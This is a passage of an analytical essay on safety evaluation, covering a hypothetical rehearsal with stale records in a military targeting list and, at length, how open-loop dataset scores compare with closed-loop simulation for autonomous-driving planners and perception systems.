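### A rehearsal with known stale records

A rehearsal could have tested the whole process by fault injection, deliberately inserting an error to see how the rest of the system responds. Organisers would put records they knew were out of date into a practice target list, then have the usual staff prepare the list at wartime speed, with no weapons involved. For some records, they would also put a correction in a separate database, as happened with the analyst's note. They would log every alert, every image a reviewer opened and every decision to keep or remove a site.

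Such a rehearsal could have distinguished between the competing explanations. If Maven gave no alert for any of the planted records, the staff were wrong to expect one. If alerts appeared and commanders passed over them, the log would have recorded that. If corrections never left the separate database, organisers would have discovered the missing link. They could also have repeated the exercise with more time, or with a civilian-harm team, to see how many more stale records people caught.

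Suppose organisers plant 20 stale records in a list of 1,000, and eight of them (40%) survive to the final version. At that rate, if 1% of the records on a real list of the same size are stale, about four wrong targets would survive. Even if staff caught all 20 planted records, the true share that slips through could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 planted records.

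Commanders reportedly knew that much of the data was old, so a rehearsal might not have changed their decision. But it would have given them an estimate of how many wrong targets to expect, which a general warning about old data does not. The organisers would also have had to check a sample of real records against recent images to find suitable examples, and they might have found the school in the process.

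A rehearsal has its own weaknesses. Staff who expect planted errors will probably look harder than usual, and a rehearsal can't fully reproduce the pressure of the first day of a war. Its results would also be useless if nobody acted on them. The warnings from Patriot's tests and the Government Accountability Office, for example, had not led to adequate fixes.

### Changes after the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. They look for facts that would rule the target out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, which suggests such checks are feasible. There are no public figures on how many stale records they miss or how many false alarms they raise.

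The new functions can compare only the information they receive. If an analyst's correction stays in an unconnected system, Maven can't use it, although it might find the same fact elsewhere. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. These could flag a school that appears on a map, but a missing map entry would not show that a building was military. Commanders could also pass over the resulting alerts, as they may have done with others in February.

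Centcom also had to get the lessons of the strike to the people still choosing targets. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, says independent findings reached Centcom in April, but only a few officers had access to what investigators learned from interviews. As of early July, the military had not ordered the broader intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years, according to KEYT. Commanders were still ordering strikes in the meantime, so other out-of-date records could have stayed in use while the explanation for this strike remained restricted.

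## The argument for closed-loop testing over dataset accuracy

Whether an error causes harm depends on what the rest of the system does with it, and a test on a static dataset leaves the rest of the system out. This is the starting point of an argument about what should count as evidence of safety:

1. A dataset score is an average over situations that the tested system did not cause.
2. The harm a system does depends on which errors it makes, when it makes them and in what order.
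3. A deployed system meets situations that its own actions produce.
4. The dataset score therefore does not determine the harm.
5. Closed-loop tests sample the situations that the system's actions produce.

The conclusion is that evidence of safety should rest more on closed-loop tests and less on dataset accuracy.

The fourth step is only that two systems with the same score can do different amounts of harm. The score could still predict harm well in practice, even if it doesn't determine it. The conclusion therefore depends on how well each kind of test predicts what a system will do. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, because researchers can run a planner both on recordings and in a simulator and compare the results. For command-and-control recommenders, published results such as those of the DASH experiments are ratings of the plans alone.

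### Averages over other drivers' situations

Most recorded driving is uneventful. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving, so a planner's average score on that dataset mostly reflects how well it drives straight.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what such an average can hide. It examines three networks that other researchers had trained on dashboard videos to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Across all the data, the weakest network was right 78.0% of the time and the strongest 83.3%. In turns, the figures were 32.4% and 50.7%.

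Testers can fix much of the problem with averages without closing the loop. They can report turns separately, as Codevilla and colleagues did, or choose harder recordings. NAVSIM, a 2024 planning benchmark built on nuPlan's real drives, is weighted toward scenes in which the car's past motion doesn't reveal what it will do next. The problem with averages is therefore mainly an argument for better datasets. But every recording starts from a situation shaped by a different driver, who may have slowed down, changed lanes or left a gap before the tested system received its first frame.

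### Equal scores, different driving

Codevilla and colleagues also directly compared networks' scores on recorded data with how well they drove. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator, while an expert program with exact knowledge of the scene controlled the speed. At several stages of training, they measured how far each network's steering departed from the expert's on recorded drives. They then had the network attempt 25 trips, including some in a town that was not in its training data.

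Among the better half of the results, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Leaving out the worse half tends to lower a correlation because it narrows the range of scores, but developers usually choose between models that are all fairly good.

Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

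One reason to prefer closed-loop testing is that average error on a dataset ignores the order of errors. A network that steers the car slightly left and right in alternate frames can have the same average error as one that always steers it slightly left, but only the second makes the car drift out of its lane.

A better formula might also solve this problem, and Codevilla and colleagues tried several. Using absolute instead of squared error raised the correlation to 0.61, and reducing each steering angle to left, straight or right raised it to 0.65. A score that counted only errors that were large relative to the correct angle identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for squared error. But adding up the errors over consecutive steps, which should have detected a lasting bias, did not improve the correlation. Schreier and colleagues similarly found that simple planner-centric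 measures of detector quality predicted driving less well than average precision did.

### Situations of the system's own making

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. When Codevilla and colleagues included drives with deliberately disturbed steering, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Including images from two extra cameras, pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly what the front camera would see if the car had turned out of its lane, so these images test whether a network would steer back. This fits the theory of compounding errors, in which a policy's behaviour away from the expert's path determines how quickly its mistakes add up.

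The same result supports an objection to closed-loop testing, because testers may not need to let the system drive if a fixed set of images can include views from off the expert's path.

However, side cameras cover only one way a car's actions change the situations it faces. They can't show how the driver behind reacts when the car cuts in, because in the recording the car never cut in. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a May 2026 comparison of two benchmarks, notes that a narrow lane change can look safe on NAVSIM because the other vehicle keeps to its recorded path. In a reactive simulation, the other driver may brake or swerve.

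The comparison also describes how the effect of a small bias could grow over a longer drive. A planner that is slightly too slow loses about 2% of its progress score in a four-second test. On a full route, it might miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. This is plausible, but the comparison does not show this sequence in actual runs.

### How trajectory error lost its standing

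Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned positions and the positions the recorded driver reached over the next few seconds. Researchers also call it L2 error or displacement error. By 2023, it was a standard way to compare driving networks on nuScenes.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how much a planner's score on the nuScenes dataset depends on perception. They built AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's speed, past trajectory and similar data, but no camera images or lidar. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used perception.

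Because the recording includes the human driver's braking, a planner that only continues slowdowns already under way will match the human's path closely, but if that planner were driving, nothing would start the braking.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) removed the past trajectory from the input because it might also have revealed part of the answer. The car's own speed and motion still dominated the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found no meaningful correlation between trajectory error and closed-loop driving. The method that ranked first in open loop in the 2023 nuPlan challenge drove poorly in closed loop.

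Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, each with a dangerous situation. AD-MLP completed none of them successfully, according to results that Guo and colleagues compiled. It also had the largest trajectory error on Bench2Drive's own recordings, at 3.64 metres, compared with 0.62 to 1.96 metres for the other networks. So trajectory error did reveal that a planner had no view of its surroundings, once the recordings were hard enough. *DriveE2E* (2025) found the same with five planners, where AD-MLP had the largest error and a success rate of only 1%. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop tests remain useful when the scenes are complex enough, but still considers closed-loop tests essential.

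Trajectory error is much worse at ranking planners that use sensor data. In Guo and colleagues' table, UniAD had a lower error than their own planner, iPad (0.73 metres against 0.97), yet UniAD succeeded on only 16% of routes and iPad on 36%. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to June 2026 and concludes that distance errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving. They often don't measure progress along the route, collisions, compliance with traffic rules, comfort or recovery from the planner's own mistakes.

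### A composite score that does predict driving

NAVSIM replaces distance with a set of checks. It takes a planner's trajectory for the next four seconds and moves a simulated car along it, while all other road users keep to their recorded paths. The planner receives no new images during those seconds, so this is still an open-loop test. The score for each scene is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

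- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within a second at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover.
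- C (comfort) is 0 if the car brakes, accelerates or turns too sharply, and 1 otherwise.

A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.92, while a plan that hits a cyclist scores 0 no matter how closely it follows the human's path.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published NAVSIM scores with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. Eight of the 15 planners had complete results on both. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table lists the planners in order of NAVSIM score.

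| Planner | NAVSIM score | Progress (EP) | Driving score | Routes completed without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
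| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. For the NAVSIM score and the driving score, ρ was 0.90 (p = 0.002), so unrelated rankings would correlate at least this strongly only 0.2% of the time. For trajectory error and the driving score, ρ was −0.36 (p = 0.43), which could easily be due to chance.

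The result for trajectory error is weaker evidence than it looks. Smaller errors should go with better driving, so testers would want an error measure to correlate negatively with driving performance. The comparison's table gives a ρ of about −0.14 instead of −0.36, and leaving out TCP, the planner with the largest error, changes ρ to +0.37. With seven planners, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so this test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

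The two correlations also come from different groups of planners and slightly different scoring rules. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt are in both groups. The NAVSIM score ranks these three in the same order as their closed-loop driving, while trajectory error ranks them in reverse. Three planners are too few to show which measure predicts closed-loop driving better, but trajectory error did worse here despite having an advantage. Bench2Drive measures it on recordings from the simulator used for the closed-loop tests, whereas NAVSIM's recordings come from real roads.

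### Where the rankings disagree

The NAVSIM score and the closed-loop driving score rank 3 of the 28 pairs of planners in opposite order. DriveSuprim has the highest NAVSIM score, but SparseDriveV2 has a higher driving score. SafeDrive has a higher NAVSIM score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 but a lower driving score than either.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* attributes SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution. SafeDrive scored best of the eight planners on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but Bench2Drive can penalise driving too slowly and NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty. This explanation doesn't fit the figures well. SafeDrive's progress score was 84.3, higher than Hydra-NeXt's 81.8 and VADv2's 82.3, yet both overtook it. The scoring rules used for the table also measure slow driving separately, so the penalty should not have lowered SafeDrive's driving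 score.

Chance could explain some of the disagreement. The driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, and most published scores come from a single run. The differences in the three reversed pairs range from 6 to 10 points.

The correlation of 0.90 is also uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98. Part of the correlation comes from the large gap between the weakest and strongest planners. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, which developers are most likely to choose between, ρ is only 0.6. The two scores also have a similar design, since both multiply progress by penalties for infractions. Their agreement is not evidence that either one predicts crashes on real roads.

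Progress had the strongest correlation with closed-loop driving of any part of the NAVSIM score, at 0.83, compared with 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The collision check probably correlated weakly because all eight planners scored so similarly on it, between 97.8 and 99.5. Multiplying only the collision, on-road and progress scores (NC × DAC × EP) matched the full formula's correlation of 0.90.

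### Comparing versions of one planner

Developers more often need to compare successive versions of the same planner. Guo and colleagues tested 20 saved versions of the planner iPad, chosen at random from the later part of its training. A composite score similar to NAVSIM's correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance, as did the score's progress component.

The collision and time-to-collision parts correlated negatively with closed-loop performance, so the versions that looked safer among recorded road users tended to drive worse when other road users could react. Guo and colleagues think the cause may be that recorded road users don't react. Comfort also correlated negatively, probably because Bench2Drive's dangerous situations often require abrupt braking. A developer who chose the version with the fewest open-loop collisions could easily have picked one of the versions that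 drove worse.

Guo and colleagues also report a negative correlation for trajectory error and consider it consistent with earlier criticism of that measure. But unless they reversed the error's sign first, a negative correlation means versions with smaller errors drove better. The 20 versions probably differed little, and iPad learned to choose plans by predicting the composite score, so other planners may show different correlations.

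Larger differences between versions may be easier to predict. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Waymo researchers found in 2025 that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law as one family of models got more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different families.

How closely open-loop results track closed-loop driving also depends on the skill tested. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested models that process both images and language, and compared their open-loop skills with their closed-loop driving. The rank correlation was 0.66 for basic grounding in the scene, 0.60 for combining information about the scene and only 0.42 for higher-level reasoning, the most complex skill.

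### What a closed-loop score can miss

Closed-loop tests put a system in situations that its own actions produce, but they can include too few scenarios or the wrong ones, as open-loop tests can with recordings. In ordinary traffic, a car can often do well by holding its lane and speed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a model can therefore score well in closed-loop tests even if it largely ignores other vehicles. The model they trained by trial and error covered 99% of the distance to its goals although it recognised impending collisions late. AD-MLP's failure on every Bench2Drive route suggests that harder scenarios can expose a planner that largely ignores other vehicles.

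Closed-loop tests can also fail to separate two planners. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, tested two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, on 85 simulated routes, 48 of which involved motorway roadworks. The two driving scores were 0.65 and 0.63. Each network drove the routes only once, and Xie and colleagues decline to rank the networks by this difference.

Caution about the observed difference is justified. If scores on individual routes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two planners' averages over 85 routes has a standard error of about 0.046, more than twice the observed difference. It would take about 1,800 routes per planner to reduce the standard error to 0.01, which would make a difference of 0.02 stand out.

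The score's components were more informative. UniAD completed more of each route on average (80% to VAD's 76%), but VAD had the better infraction score (0.85 to 0.79, where 1 means no penalties). Xie and colleagues conclude that UniAD drove more aggressively. They argue that open-loop tests can't show this trade-off because the recording fixes the car's progress. That is true of trajectory error, but NAVSIM estimates progress over four seconds.

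On real recordings, VAD had a smaller trajectory error than UniAD by day (0.62 metres versus 0.74), and UniAD had a slightly smaller error at night (0.90 metres versus 0.94). These results don't show whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving, because the networks tested on recordings were trained on real data, while those tested in closed loop were trained only on simulated data.

Closed-loop measures can also disagree with each other, so testers still have to decide what counts as driving well. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, the average share of the distance completed correlated at only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions.

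### Cost, repeatability and finding the fault

Scoring a detector on a recorded dataset is far quicker than driving with it in a simulator, as Schreier and colleagues' test showed. It also normally gives the same result each time, so a developer can detect a small improvement without hundreds of repeated runs.

Datasets also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. When two detectors process the same recording, any difference in their output comes from the detectors. In a closed-loop test, the first difference can send the car along another path, so the detectors then receive different images. If one car crashes, the crash alone doesn't show whether the detector, the predictor or the planner caused it.

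These are good reasons to keep using datasets during development. A team could score hundreds of versions on recordings, then drive only the best 20 in a simulator. The iPad results show a risk in this method, because a badly chosen open-loop score would lead the team to discard good versions before driving them. The team would also need to drive some of the rejected versions to check that low scores still predicted poor driving.

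### Choosing the better planner or showing that one is safe enough

A good open-loop score may be enough for choosing between planners whose abilities differ widely. Ranking planners by NAVSIM score put 25 of 28 pairs in the correct order, and a wrong choice during development usually wastes only time.

Ranking planners doesn't establish that the best one is safe enough for public roads. SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score of the eight planners and a collision score of 98.5 on NAVSIM, yet it failed to complete 66 of the 220 Bench2Drive routes (30%) without an infraction. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains a dangerous situation, so this is not an estimate of how often the planner would fail in normal traffic, but it shows that a high open-loop score doesn't guarantee that a planner can handle such situations.

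The closed-loop driving score doesn't measure safety either. A car that completed every route but hit one pedestrian on each would score 50, more than UniAD's 45.8.

Deciding whether a system is safe enough requires an estimate of the harm it will do. For a car, the expected harm per kilometre is

sum over all situations s of f(s) × p(s) × h(s)

where f(s) is how often the car meets situation s per kilometre, p(s) is the probability that it fails there, and h(s) is the average harm when it does. Closed-loop tests can estimate p(s) for the whole system, whereas a detector's accuracy is only one of the things that affect it. Estimating f(s) requires records of real driving, so datasets remain necessary even if closed-loop tests provide most of the evidence about failures.

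The car's own behaviour also affects f(s). Suppose two planners each fail in one of every 1,000 emergency stops. One keeps a long distance from the car ahead and needs an emergency stop every 10,000 km, while the other follows closely and needs one every 1,000 km. On average, the first fails once every 10 million km and the second once every million. A closed-loop test that began each run with the car ahead already braking hard would make them look equally safe. To find the difference, testers would have to let each planner drive long enough to get into emergencies by itself.

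Closed-loop tests need many runs. Even if a planner completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, its true failure rate on similar routes could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require about 30,000 routes without a failure. A simulator can provide that many, but the result would apply to real roads only if the simulated sensors and road users behaved enough like real ones.

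## Closing the loop in simulation

Testers can close the loop without putting a car on the road. If they know how often a detector fails in each situation, they can calculate how its failures combine as the car moves. They can also simulate the traffic and either give the planner a false object list or run the real detector on simulated camera images. More realistic methods need more computing and can let more of the simulator's own errors affect the result.

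### Calculating the effect of misses

Suppose a car's detector has five chances to detect a pedestrian as the car approaches her, and the car can stop in time only if the detector reports her on one of the first three. The table gives the probability that each of two detectors will miss her on each chance.

| Detector | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
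| A | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 86.6% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 87.0% |

If misses are independent, the probability that the car brakes late is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.60% with detector A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.94% with detector B. B has the better average accuracy only because it never misses at the fourth and fifth looks, when the car can no longer stop in time. If misses tend to persist, the probabilities are higher, up to 10% for A and 15% for B.

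The ranking also depends on the car's speed. In a slower car that could still stop after the fourth look, B would never cause late braking, while A would cause it in 0.03% of approaches.

This calculation is a small Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Its states are the three looks, "braking" and "too late". For a larger system, testers list every relevant state, such as each combination of position and speed, and calculate the probability of moving from state s to state s′:

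P(s → s′) = sum of r(y | s) over all readings y that make the controller move the system from s to s′

Here r(y | s) is the probability that perception reports y in state s, which testers can estimate from a labelled dataset. They treat failure as a state the system never leaves, so raising the matrix of transition probabilities between states to the power H gives the chance of a failure within H steps.

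Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied this method to a simple model of a car that has to stop just before a pedestrian. At each step, the detector labels her correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step. If it starts at ten units with just enough room to stop, it needs nine readings of "pedestrian" or "object" in a row and then a correct reading at the last step:

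(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The car therefore stops where it should in about 9% of runs (the paper misprints the result as 0.895). With the same detector, a car limited to one unit of speed succeeds about 67% of the time, because it can stop in a single step and so only its last reading matters.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. They assumed that the pedestrian stays still and that the detector's error rates are the same at every distance.

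### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) lets the error rates depend on the system's position. It studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far it has turned. The table shows how well TaxiNet estimated the position on 11,108 labelled images.

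| True position | Images | Correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | Centre (38%) |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | Centre (63%) |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | Right (15%) |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | Centre (34%) |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | Right (40%) |

TaxiNet is most accurate on the centre line and much less accurate near the edges, where mistakes are most dangerous. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because the training images came mainly from aircraft following the line.

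The published tables show how these errors combine. Suppose the aircraft is far left and has turned left. In the model, it leaves the taxiway at the next step unless it steers right. The controller fails to steer right only if TaxiNet reads the position as centred (38.2%) and the heading as straight (4.3%), a combination with a probability of about 1.6%. In the mirror-image case, far right and turned right, TaxiNet reads the heading correctly only 52% of the time. Under the same rules, the aircraft then has about a 20% probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

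These figures are based on the assumption that errors in position and heading are independent. If the same poor images cause both errors, the 1.6% could be as high as 4.3%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard that rejects any image TaxiNet is likely to misread and takes another. About 82% of the images passed, and TaxiNet read the position correctly in 66% of these, compared with 62% of all images. The guard lowered the calculated probability of failure. The system stops trying after a set number of consecutive rejections. With a limit of three, this would happen about 0.6% of the time if rejections were independent, but more often if glare spoiled every image taken from the same spot.

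The calculation takes under a tenth of a second for 30 steps on a laptop. When it also calculated confidence intervals, the program could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

### When the error rates are wrong

A Markov chain gives a misleading result if the test images differ from those the system will encounter. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

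Averaging the error rates for the two conditions understates the chance of long runs of errors. If half of all journeys take place in the dark, the average error rate is about 27%, which gives a 0.16% probability that TaxiNet misreads five images in a row. Calculating that probability separately for each condition and then averaging gives about 1.0%, more than six times as high, because nearly all such runs occur in the dark.

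Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate chain for each condition and join them in the order the conditions occur. They also derive an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds for any order, so testers don't need to predict when the light will change. But someone still has to identify the relevant conditions and collect images for each, and the result doesn't cover a condition nobody thought of, such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

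In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine two other ways a chain can make a dangerous system look safe. The estimated miss rate can be too low by chance when the sample is small, or because one state covers too wide a range. Suppose a state covers distances from 20 to 40 metres, and the detector finds 95% of pedestrians at 20 metres but only 65% at 40. If most test images come from the near end, the estimated miss rate will be too low for an approaching car, which always enters the state at the far end.

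Their method replaces each probability with a range wide enough to allow for both problems, then uses the worst values in the range. They tested it on an automatic braking system in the CARLA simulator, using YOLO11, a widely used object detector. The method's safety estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler methods.

Testers can also work without error rates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and works out what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe. Unrepresentative images therefore can't skew the result. However, Watson and colleagues point out that developers can't use such conditions to estimate how likely a failure is if the network doesn't meet them.

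### Injecting errors into simulated traffic

Markov chains become unmanageable when several road users move at once. If each of five objects can be in 1,000 states, together they have 10¹⁵ combinations. Testers can instead simulate the traffic as moving shapes, without images, and alter the object list before it reaches the planner. They run the same scene with and without the fault, so any difference in the outcome comes from the fault. Tanaka and colleagues injected faults this way by shifting and rotating objects in nuPlan.

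Trying every possible fault isn't practical. In a 30-second drive at ten frames per second, a one-second miss of one object can start at nearly 300 different moments, and two such misses can start at more than 40,000 combinations of moments. Most of these faults would also be unlike the errors real detectors make.

A perception error model takes the true objects in a scene and produces the list that a particular detector might have reported. Earlier models usually altered each object separately, so they couldn't reproduce errors that depend on several objects, and many couldn't add ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there). In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that processes all the objects and the map together. It can add ghosts, duplicate a vehicle along the camera's line of sight, or make similar mistakes about a whole row of parked cars.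 Random numbers determine which plausible pattern of errors it produces.

Hanselmann and colleagues trained EMPERROR to imitate three camera detectors on nuScenes recordings. They then searched for values for its random inputs that moved a planner's path closer to another road user, keeping each value within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean. The planner had already been trained on each detector's real output, including its ordinary errors. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner's path led to a collision.

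| Detector | Real detector output | Typical EMPERROR output | Search within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase was 85%, for BEVFormer. For DETR3D, Hanselmann and colleagues found that the errors behind these collisions were no larger than the detector's usual ones. The planner most often reacted by braking suddenly or by accelerating in stationary traffic.

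A search of up to 500 steps found a collision in 6.20% of scenes. This is good evidence that plausible errors can make this planner fail, but the figure is not an estimate of its collision rate on the road. The planner was also a simple one built for the study. The test was open-loop because Hanselmann and colleagues checked each three-second plan against a recorded scene.

The same model could supply errors to a moving simulated car, but it learned from recordings of human driving. If the planner let the car drift out of its lane, the real detector might make mistakes that don't appear in those recordings, as TaxiNet did near the edges of the taxiway.

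### Simulators that produce images

A simulator that produces images lets testers use the real detector instead of a model of its errors. The table shows the main types of these simulators. Their listed strengths and weaknesses largely follow *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026).

| Type | How it produces images | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine, such as CARLA | Draws a 3D scene that developers have built | Exact control over every object | Images and traffic differ from real ones |
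| Reconstruction, such as NeuRAD or Street Gaussians | Fits a 3D model to recorded images, then shows it from new positions | Looks like the recorded street | Artefacts where the recording had poor views |
| Generative model, such as OmniDreams | Predicts the next images from earlier ones and the car's movement | Can show events that no camera recorded | Hard to control precisely, and may invent objects |

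### A higher score and worse driving

*Beyond the Benchmark* used OmniDreams to test a published planner that the study's researchers had moved to a new vehicle and location. They had 13.2 kilometres of recorded city driving from that location. The closed-loop test consisted of 90 four-second events. The original planner had failed half of these in open loop, so the success rates do not represent ordinary driving.

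| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Trained on local human driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then trained to raise its open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Trained instead on the path the car actually follows | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

To explain the drop to 78.1%, the researchers held the camera images fixed and changed only the planner's speed reading. They found that the first part of each plan was too fast for the current speed, by 0.18 metres per second in the published planner and by 0.70 after training on the open-loop score. The car follows only about the first half second of a plan before it makes a new one, so each new plan repeats the error. If seven plans in a row each added 0.70 metres per second, the car would be going almost 5 metres per second too fast.

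The open-loop score hardly reflects this error because it covers the whole plan. When the researchers sped up the first part of human drivers' paths by 1 metre per second, the average score changed by less than 0.001.

The most successful version of the training updated the simulated car's speed and position after each plan but kept the recorded images. One run took 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when *Beyond the Benchmark* also generated new images, and the slower training produced a slightly lower success rate (93.0%). Updating only the car's speed and position was therefore enough to correct the speed error. This worked because the camera view changes little in a few seconds, but it would not reveal errors that arise when the view does change.

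The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the drop. The fall from 82.2% to 78.1% is about four events out of 90, which could easily be due to chance, while the rise from 84.4% to 95.2% is about ten. The drop also did not recur on NAVSIM, where training on the open-loop score raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%.

### Training on generated emergencies

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few near-collisions, so Theocharous and colleagues generated them. Their program reconstructs a recorded street and sends one of its vehicles towards a point on the recorded car's path, usually timing it so that both arrive together. It then calculates how the car could have steered or braked to avoid the collision, and renders the camera images that this response would have produced. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a possible collision course. The researchers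 selected 259 of these for rendering, and 188 passed their quality checks.

They trained two planners on 100 of these scenes and ordinary recordings. They tested the planners in open loop on 20 other generated scenes and in closed loop on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark of dangerous situations that uses a different reconstruction method.

| Measure | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
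|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop trajectory error at 3 seconds | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |
| Open-loop collisions at 3 seconds | 9.6% | 3.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| Closed-loop collisions | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD's trajectory error fell by almost 90%, but it crashed nearly as often as before in closed-loop simulation. SparseDrive's closed-loop collisions fell by almost half, even though its trajectory error rose. Open-loop collisions fell for both planners, as closed-loop collisions did, but they fell more for UniAD, which improved less in closed loop.

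The difference may arise because SparseDrive chooses from a set of typical paths, to which the researchers had added nine evasive ones. But collisions rose to 57.0% when the researchers added these paths without further training. Theocharous and colleagues did not test whether the planners' designs explain the different results.

UniAD's improvement of 1.5 percentage points is about what chance would produce even if all 2,000 runs per planner were independent, and they probably aren't, because each scenario accounts for 100 runs. SparseDrive's improvement is much larger, but the researchers kept the training checkpoint with the best closed-loop performance. If they used NeuroNCAP to choose it, the 28.2% is probably somewhat optimistic. The training also made SparseDrive less accurate on ordinary nuScenes recordings, where its trajectory error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

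### Comparing a simulator with the road

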